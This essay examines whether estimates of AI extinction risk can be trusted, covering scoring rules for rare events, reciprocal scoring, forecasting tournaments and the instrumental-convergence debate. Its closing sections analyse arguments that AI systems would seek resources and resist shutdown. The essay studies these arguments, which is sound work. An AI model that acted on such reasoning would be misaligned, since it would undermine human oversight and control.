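Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the rarity problem with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does so unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million.

F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that, to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead, someone would have to score on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster using the logarithmic score, or a trillion using the Brier score.

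These figures come from comparing F's advantage with the luck in the scores. F and G follow the same rule for 99% of events. For the other 1%, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is roughly equal to G's floor, 0.01, so across all events it is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The Brier score squares the error, so F's advantage is about 0.0001 on the rare events and about 0.000001 across all events.

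Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score, which measures how widely scores scatter around their average, at about 0.1. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the typical error to the square root of 0.1/N, which must be well below F's advantage before anyone can be confident that F is ahead. N must therefore be well above ten million for the logarithmic score and well above a hundred billion for the Brier score. In general, if G's floor is ε, the required number grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, which raise the totals to about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

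### The same forecasters on the same questions

In the example, F and G forecast different sets of events, whereas statisticians normally compare competing forecasts over the same set. Forecasters' Brier scores depend partly on which events they forecast. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses and about 0.01 on events with a 1% chance. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) concludes that the score is not a valid way to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

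Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out what happens if F and G answer the same questions. Whenever the true chance of an event is 1% or more, F and G give the same forecast, so they get the same score however the event turns out. One can get ahead of the other only on events with a true chance below 1%.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.2%, and F forecasts 0.2% while G forecasts 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic penalty is 0.008 smaller than G's. If it does happen, F's penalty is 1.61 larger. F's average advantage is therefore 0.998 × 0.008 − 0.002 × 1.61, or about 0.0048. When the same calculation is averaged across all true probabilities between 0 and 1%, F's advantage is about 0.0025 per question, with a variance of about 0.0025.

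For a 95% chance that F leads, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its typical error. The number of questions is then

N ≈ 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100.

F and G need about 1,100 questions if every question has a true probability below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred is that rare, so they need about 110,000. With the Brier score, they need slightly fewer in this case, about 81,000. All these figures are rough because they assume that luck follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit when only five or six of the 1,100 rare events are likely to happen. But they are still thousands or millions of times smaller than the figures in the essay.

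A real evaluator wouldn't know which events have true probabilities below 1%, but could select the questions on which the two forecasters disagree. The selection must happen before the outcomes are known because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, evaluations that look only at the extreme events that occurred are misleading. G always beats F on the rare events that happen, because G gave them a higher probability. Someone who remembers only the disasters will therefore overrate alarmists, while remembering only the false alarms favors people who said there was nothing to worry about.

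A simpler test needs only one forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are in fact almost impossible. If 1% were right, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none would is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 0.05. So if none happens, that is fairly good evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are too high. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore reveal systematic overestimation of this kind, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "empirically undetectable".

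The test also works against reassuring forecasters. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is 1%. There is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, but by the forecaster's numbers that chance was 0.03%.

The required number of events grows as the probabilities shrink. Ruling out a probability of 1% takes about 300 events, none of which happens. Ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. A record can therefore separate a forecaster who says 1% from one who says one in a million fairly easily, but showing that one in a million is right and one in 100,000 is wrong would take an enormous record. The events also have to be independent. If a forecaster estimates the chance that each of 300 banks will fail, and one financial crisis could bring them all down, the forecasts provide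 much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

### What a mathematical result says about extremes

Statisticians have proved something that sounds like Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Brehmer and Strokorb's *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) shows that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate a correct forecast of a quantity, such as rainfall, from one that is wrong about its most extreme values. A forecast can be wrong about sufficiently extreme values and still have an average score arbitrarily close to that of the correct forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

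Despite this result, a large enough number of questions will reveal G's error, because G's floor stays at 1% and so F's average advantage stays the same size. Allen and colleagues propose checking forecasts of extremes directly, by comparing how often the outcome passed a high threshold with the forecast frequency, and then looking at how far past the threshold it went. They tried this on European rainfall forecasts. Counting how many of 300 unlikely events happened is a crude version of their frequency comparison.

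Rarity is therefore less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Forecasters could build records on hundreds of unlikely events, such as coups, bank failures or large earthquakes in a given month. If G kept giving coups a 1% chance and they happened much less often than that, people would have some reason to suspect that G's 1% for AI extinction came from the same habit of overestimating unlikely events.

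But the events that forecasters can practise on are very different from AI extinction. Someone who can tell a 1% chance of a coup from a 0.01% chance has learned something about coups, or perhaps about unlikely political events in general. Scoring more coup forecasts would make us more certain of that skill without showing that it extends to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the election forecaster and the aliens illustrates this well, and it holds however many elections the forecaster has called.

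### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Delay may be easier to get around. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the truth too.

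The method can go wrong if forecasters expect little effort from each other. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. In each case, nobody has a reason to change their answer alone, because they would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) that this is why the method needs good forecasters who know that the others are good too.

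Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The Brier group could win money for accuracy, measured by Brier score, and the reciprocal group for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

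This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was trying to match forecasts that other people had good reason to make accurate. On a question about extinction, none of the forecasters would have that incentive.

In a second study, two teams of highly accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Covid-19 work as a case where reciprocal scoring did as well as traditional scoring, but that result comes from the first study. Nobody could directly check the policy estimates, since most were for policies the country didn't adopt.

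Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Alexander added that agreement with the best research wouldn't have impressed him much either, because the forecasters could have found the same paper he did and copied its results.

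The forecasters also predicted total American deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, which people could check. Their median was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. Reciprocal scoring cannot reward someone for being right when everyone else shares an error, so a forecaster who privately expected 379,000 would have scored better by saying something close to 280,000.

Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which one forecaster knows something that the other team probably doesn't. Their remedy is large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all 50 members of a team miss it is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But this doesn't help if everyone has the same information and misjudges it in the same way. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce such shared errors.

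Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method would work for AI extinction. It assumes that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, but they think there is too little evidence for effort to help much. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other's answers, but they can now look up the medians from the 2022 tournament. Later forecasts might therefore converge on those numbers even if the forecasters had learned nothing.

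*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes more modest claims for the method. It proposes using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary scoring, and argues that the method would be worth having even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That seems reasonable. Reciprocal scoring can make people work harder on a question nobody can yet answer, and it can show whether careful people agree, but it can't show that they are right.

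### Whether a unique event can have a probability

Some critics took Narayanan and Kapoor to be saying that probabilities for unique events make no sense. The podcast Doom Debates (2024) accused them, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian thinking, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises in light of evidence. On that view, a person can sensibly assign a probability to something that can happen only once.

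Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) had defended such probabilities at length, partly on practical grounds. Engineers might call it very unlikely that people will reach Mars, Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050. The chances differ greatly, and percentages express the difference more clearly than adverbs do.

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't need to show how much its author knows. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin they suspect is biased without knowing which way. People who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. Alexander thinks a scientist's 20% chance of AI catastrophe likewise summarises what the scientist believes without replacing the reasons for it.

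Alexander also argues that if Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, there is no reason not to call that number the chance of impeachment. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who used its numbers would do better than one who guessed.

This works well for impeachment but less well for extinction. The evidence that Samotsvety's 17% has these properties comes from many forecasts with known outcomes, and AI extinction has none. Alexander accepts that people should be less sure of their probabilities about AI than of those about politics or Mars, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a tentative opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that people who object to that figure show they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

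*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), from the podcast Increments, disputes all five of Alexander's arguments and is especially scornful of the 50%. A well-known difficulty with that number is that ignorance doesn't favour one way of dividing up the future over another. A person who knows nothing might divide it into extinction and survival and give each 50%, or into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, and give each a third. This is a problem for Alexander's starting point, but not for the claim that people who know a few relevant things can put a number on their opinion.

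Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that numbers show how people would change their minds. In one example, an optimist puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The optimist, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who had expected the attack, goes up only to 10.2%.

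The optimist's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the optimist's original figure. The slip arguably helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the optimist had called everything "very unlikely". Dickens found a similar problem in a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI, which is only one way it could happen. Checks like these can expose careless estimates before the outcome is known, but estimates that pass them may still be badly wrong.

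Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander less than the titles of their pieces suggest. They "largely agree" with him that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they think private decision-makers may find them useful. They argue that the existing numbers are too unreliable and too poorly justified to be a basis for public policy, but they allow that this could change. Alexander's arguments mostly show that people may state a number and that doing so makes them clearer, and neither point shows that the number is accurate.

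One compromise is to state a range instead of a single figure. In the online discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one participant suggested that the range should widen as events become less like anything in the past. Another objected that a range is not a probability, because anyone who gives one is refusing to give a median. This is true, and it makes a range hard to score or use in a calculation. But a forecaster who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%" has still ruled out one in a million, and has to justify that just as someone who says 5% has to justify that figure.

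## Whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones

Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, but some people have good records on shorter-range questions. If their skill transfers to AI risk, their estimates deserve extra weight and the lack of direct practice matters less. Most of these forecasters learned on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or two, so their skill would have to transfer both to a new subject and to forecasts about the rest of the century.

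### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. They worked through four stages of discussion over four months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

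The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

If short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions, a government should presumably give more weight to the superforecasters' judgments, since they, unlike the AI experts, are known to have that skill. If it doesn't, the superforecasters are thoughtful outsiders who mostly know less about AI than the experts.

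### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

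| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

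These four outcomes are far from independent, because one general improvement in language models raises all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of the speed of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is a real but modest advantage. Multiplying the four probabilities, as if the outcomes were independent, would put the advantage at about 65 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured only 10,000. The superforecasters expected slower change on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate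 technology and less accurate on AI.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), by a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, warns that people who practise on short-range questions may learn to assume that things usually change more slowly than people expect. That rule works well for forecasts about next year but may fail over thirty years, and a forecaster who has absorbed it without noticing won't know when to drop it. The essay also notes that Samotsvety expected more transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did, so even someone who wants to defer to proven forecasters has to decide which ones.

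The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change method but not the trend method. The short period helped the simple methods, since many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

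### What the missing correlation means

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants who were right about 2025 were therefore not clearly more or less worried about long-range risk than the others.

This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. The institute could compare short-range accuracy only with people's long-range beliefs, because nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 1% and skill transfers perfectly. The best forecasters would all say about 1%. The worst would give scattered estimates, but if as many were too high as too low, their median would also be 1%. The correlation between short-range accuracy and estimated risk would then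 be zero despite the transfer. Researchers could check whether better forecasters' estimates are closer together, as they would be in this case, but people can also agree on a wrong answer.

Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rank people reliably. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) used a mathematical model of forecasting contests to show that even 100 questions are often too few to identify who is more accurate in the long run. In a simple case, 38 events each have a true chance of 50%. One forecaster says 50% every time, and a second picks 60% or 40% at random. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever at least 21 of the 38 guesses lean the right way, which happens about 31% of the time. With 100 events, the second forecaster still gets the better score about 14% of the time.

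Luck on this scale can hide a real relationship. If a quarter of the variation in participants' scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the threshold for statistical significance, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time.

The superforecasters had shown real skill by staying accurate over hundreds of earlier questions. But the tournament included hardly anyone unskilled to compare them with. The difference between its groups was a tenth of the gap between participants and the public, so comparing the groups can reveal little about how much skill helps.

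A second survey found a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the 2025 forecasts of 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely. About half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That half averaged −0.014 on benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is small, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

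Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ greatly on when transformative AI will come. This is largely because they disagree about how strongly a high score indicates progress towards it, which next year's scores can't settle. If disputes about AI risk are often like this one, short-range questions mainly let forecasters practise predicting things both sides already agree about.

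### Extreme views about the distant future

Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These believers also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would predict.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Someone who makes a wild forecast for 2100 runs less risk of embarrassment than someone who makes one for 2024, which can soon be checked. They think this also explains why four months of discussion changed so few minds, which would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence carefully.

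A simpler explanation is that the worried participants thought the danger lay decades ahead. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Even a constant yearly risk would produce much of the pattern. If one forecaster puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.3% each year and another puts it at 0.005%, their totals over three years are 0.9% and 0.015%, less than one percentage point apart. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, their totals are 21% and 0.4%.

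The worried participants' mistakes about other people are slight evidence for Karger and colleagues' account, since expecting a danger in the 2040s is no reason to misjudge what everyone else thinks. But a person can have good grounds for a belief and still overestimate how many people share it. Asking the same people about several dates between now and 2100, and about risks other than AI, would help separate the two explanations. If remote feedback is the cause, their forecasts should become more extreme the further away the date is, on any subject they feel strongly about. If they expect dangerous AI at a certain time, their AI forecasts should rise around then, but their forecasts for other risks shouldn't.

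Confirmation-seeking could affect sceptics just as much, because a forecaster who says 0.01% for 2100 is equally safe from being proved wrong. Extreme scepticism is harder to notice because 0.01% looks almost the same as the superforecasters' median on a percentage scale, even though, as a ratio, it is as far below that median as 14% is above it.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

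Short-range questions may not be able to test some long-range beliefs about AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes people who expect AI to seem safe until it suddenly turns on humanity, and who have no strong views about what will happen before then. Their short-range record, good or bad, is little evidence of whether they are right about that sudden turn.

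### Forecasts since 2025

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters for new forecasts. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. It solved five of 15 problems, so the score is a rough measure, but the forecast was still far too low.

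Todd (2026), a member of the panel, has since checked more of its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. But they were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

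Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September.

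Superforecasters' skill has carried over poorly to AI progress, even a few months ahead. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, have underestimated AI progress too, so human psychology may not be the main reason. The methods may suit subjects where the recent past is a good guide and change is usually slow. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is anything unusual to explain. One burst of fast progress can also make dozens of forecasts wrong at once, so there have been fewer independent failures than missed forecasts.

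This also limits how much credit the company leaders deserve. People who always expect fast progress will look skilled in any period when progress is fast. AI researchers have been lucky in a similar way before. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander discusses a 2016 survey in which 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. By 2023 their predictions seemed remarkably accurate. They had put six milestones too early and six too late, and had expected AI to write good high school essays in exactly the year Alexander judged that it did.

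But when Katja Grace, who ran that survey, asked the same questions again in 2022, the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers predicted, including eight that came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance. The respondents even predicted that some milestones AI had already reached were still several years away. Only 45 of the 740 respondents had answered both surveys, so the worse answers came mostly from different people. Alexander suspects that both groups chose a number of years based on how hard each task sounded, and that the 2016 group's numbers were about right by luck.

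Feedback seems to help some people with short-range AI questions. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd blames two mistakes. One was expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to fall partway back to its old rate. The other was treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when these scores tend to follow a curve on which the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. Todd reports better forecasts after correcting both mistakes, but this feedback was only about how fast test scores rise.

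### Skill in one subject and not in another

People who are good at forecasting AI benchmarks have often been worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey were very close on some benchmarks. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share who did.

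The respondents didn't fully recognise that revenue was harder for them to predict. Some gave ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 80% of the time. The ranges contained it about 87% of the time for two of the benchmarks and only 58% of the time for revenue. This is the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein described, and it appeared within one survey, in forecasts that looked one year ahead.

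Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and it was close on the size of the largest training runs. It was mostly wrong about politics and culture. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, but neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* has also been roughly right about technology, but it wrongly forecast that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

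People remember *What 2026 Looks Like* partly because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of how accurate a typical five-year forecast is. The contrast between its two halves is more useful, since the same person wrote both at the same time. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that we can't predict how the public will respond to an accident or whether America and China will negotiate by extending a trend line.

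Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how capable it becomes and on what governments and companies do about it. Neither side of the 2022 tournament has a good record on both. Superforecasters have practised forecasting what governments do but have been poor at judging AI's capabilities, while the people best at judging capabilities have a weak record on governments. A team could include both groups, but someone would still have to judge how AI's capabilities and the response to them combine, and nobody has a record of doing that.

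The superforecasters' errors about AI should affect how much people trust their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, but the size of the effect depends on their reasons for the estimate. Some may have thought extinction unlikely because they expected progress to be slow, and they now have a good reason to raise their estimates. Others may have expected people to keep control of even very capable AI, and AI's gold-medal result in mathematics is little evidence against that view.

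### How far ahead the skill lasts

There is little direct evidence about longer periods. Coefficient Giving examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than forecasts for less than a year. But two years is still a short time. In a passage from *Superforecasting* (2015) quoted in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of his political experts fell steadily towards chance by five years, and that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out except in obvious ways. The later success of nuclear specialists in forecasting over 25 years is an exception, on a subject that changes slowly.

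The same essay cites a more hopeful finding by the software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists. Those who did relatively well knew their subjects deeply and tended to have learned from earlier mistakes, while those who did badly applied a few big ideas to everything and rarely examined their failures. So the habit of checking and correcting may help with long-range forecasts even when a person's particular intuitions don't. But Luu's review can't separate the effect of that habit from that of subject knowledge, because the better futurists tended to have both.

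Sarma and colleagues call extending track-record methods to long-range questions an open problem, and recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. If they do, that will be better evidence than the 2025 results, but eight years is only about a tenth of the time from 2022 to 2100.

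## Whether a good argument needs a practised judge

Nobody's forecasting record yet shows whose estimate of AI risk to trust, but people who give reasons for their estimates may not need such a record. A doctor who recommends a drug without explaining why is asking patients to rely on the doctor's skill, so they can fairly ask how earlier patients fared. Someone who argues step by step from stated premises is asking only that other people examine the argument. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look for a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. If the argument has neither flaw, its conclusion is true regardless of who wrote it.

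Stuart Armstrong's work with Sotala found little reason to trust predicted dates for AI. In an early online comment, Armstrong called expert opinion nearly worthless for dates but thought some conclusions about how AI systems would behave were far more solid, because they depended more on arguments than on expertise. Armstrong gave the example of the iPhone. Forecasters had failed to predict it, but it still obeyed the laws of economics and competitors still copied it. Similarly, Armstrong thought people could have no idea when AI would arrive and still be fairly confident that it would be dangerous.

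The iPhone comparison is generous, because economists had watched thousands of other products compete. Armstrong's example of a solid result about AI was a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. Philosophers have since examined the paper's central argument closely enough to show how much an argument can establish without a practised judge.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

An AI system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can't do so while switched off, and it could calculate more with more computers. The same is true of a system that makes paperclips or looks for a cure for cancer. Omohundro and later Nick Bostrom concluded that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

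People who fear a catastrophe add further steps. Joe Carlsmith's well-known version has six premises. The part about how AI systems behave is roughly as follows.

| Step | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Some future AI systems will have goals and choose actions that serve them. | Empirical |
| For most goals, more resources and continued operation would help. | Mostly logic, once someone has described the choices a system faces |
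| A system that chooses effective means therefore has some reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. | Logic |
| That reason will usually outweigh the costs, the risks and the system's other goals. | Estimate of likelihood |
| Systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. | Estimate of likelihood |

### From "would have reason to" to "probably will"

Bostrom inferred what an AI system would be likely to pursue directly from what would be useful to it. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

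Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about conflicting goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad adds that people who do seek power usually want only a modest amount. Most want a salary, few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems will seek a great deal of power, not just some.

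Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources so easily that it would have little reason not to. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the system doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about its desires. The argument was supposed to work without such assumptions. Gallow's answer is only partly right, because a more capable system would also fail less often, and its chance of failure doesn't depend on what it wants.

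Gallow's and Thorstad's examples show that the inference is invalid, but they give little evidence of how AI systems will behave. People who refuse to rob banks have human values and a human upbringing, and an AI system may have nothing equivalent.

### What the critics and their opponents proved

Gallow also worked out what follows if nobody knows anything about a system's goals, by assuming that the value the system gives each possible future is random. When the system makes a single choice between two options with different expected results, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one example with three options, the probabilities were about 38%, 33% and 29%.

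Gallow found that longer sequences of choices produce a bias towards options that keep more choices open later, and a bias towards the system keeping its present desires. Gallow found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. If a system is very disruptive, keeping it running may even leave more to chance than shutting it down.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied that the original idea contains some truth. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. Suppose an agent in position A could do everything it could do in position B, and something else as well. Tarsney proved that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B. If A also lets the agent shift the probabilities at least slightly in every direction, the agent is almost certain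 to choose A.

Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, while one that survives can still choose to do nothing. But this assumes that being destroyed and surviving but doing nothing lead to the same outcome. Gallow had argued that real choices are rarely like this, because an agent may care about how a result comes about. For example, a system devoted to calculating pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to seize more computers. Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions and suggests that, if we know nothing about their goals, they are no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The bias towards power might therefore remain, but Tarsney leaves the full analysis to later work.

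Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving the rest at one-sixth each.

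An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should choose the first option, because it can then be certain of avoiding that outcome. The second option would give it only a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should choose the second option, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. Nobody can say which option agents will usually choose without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

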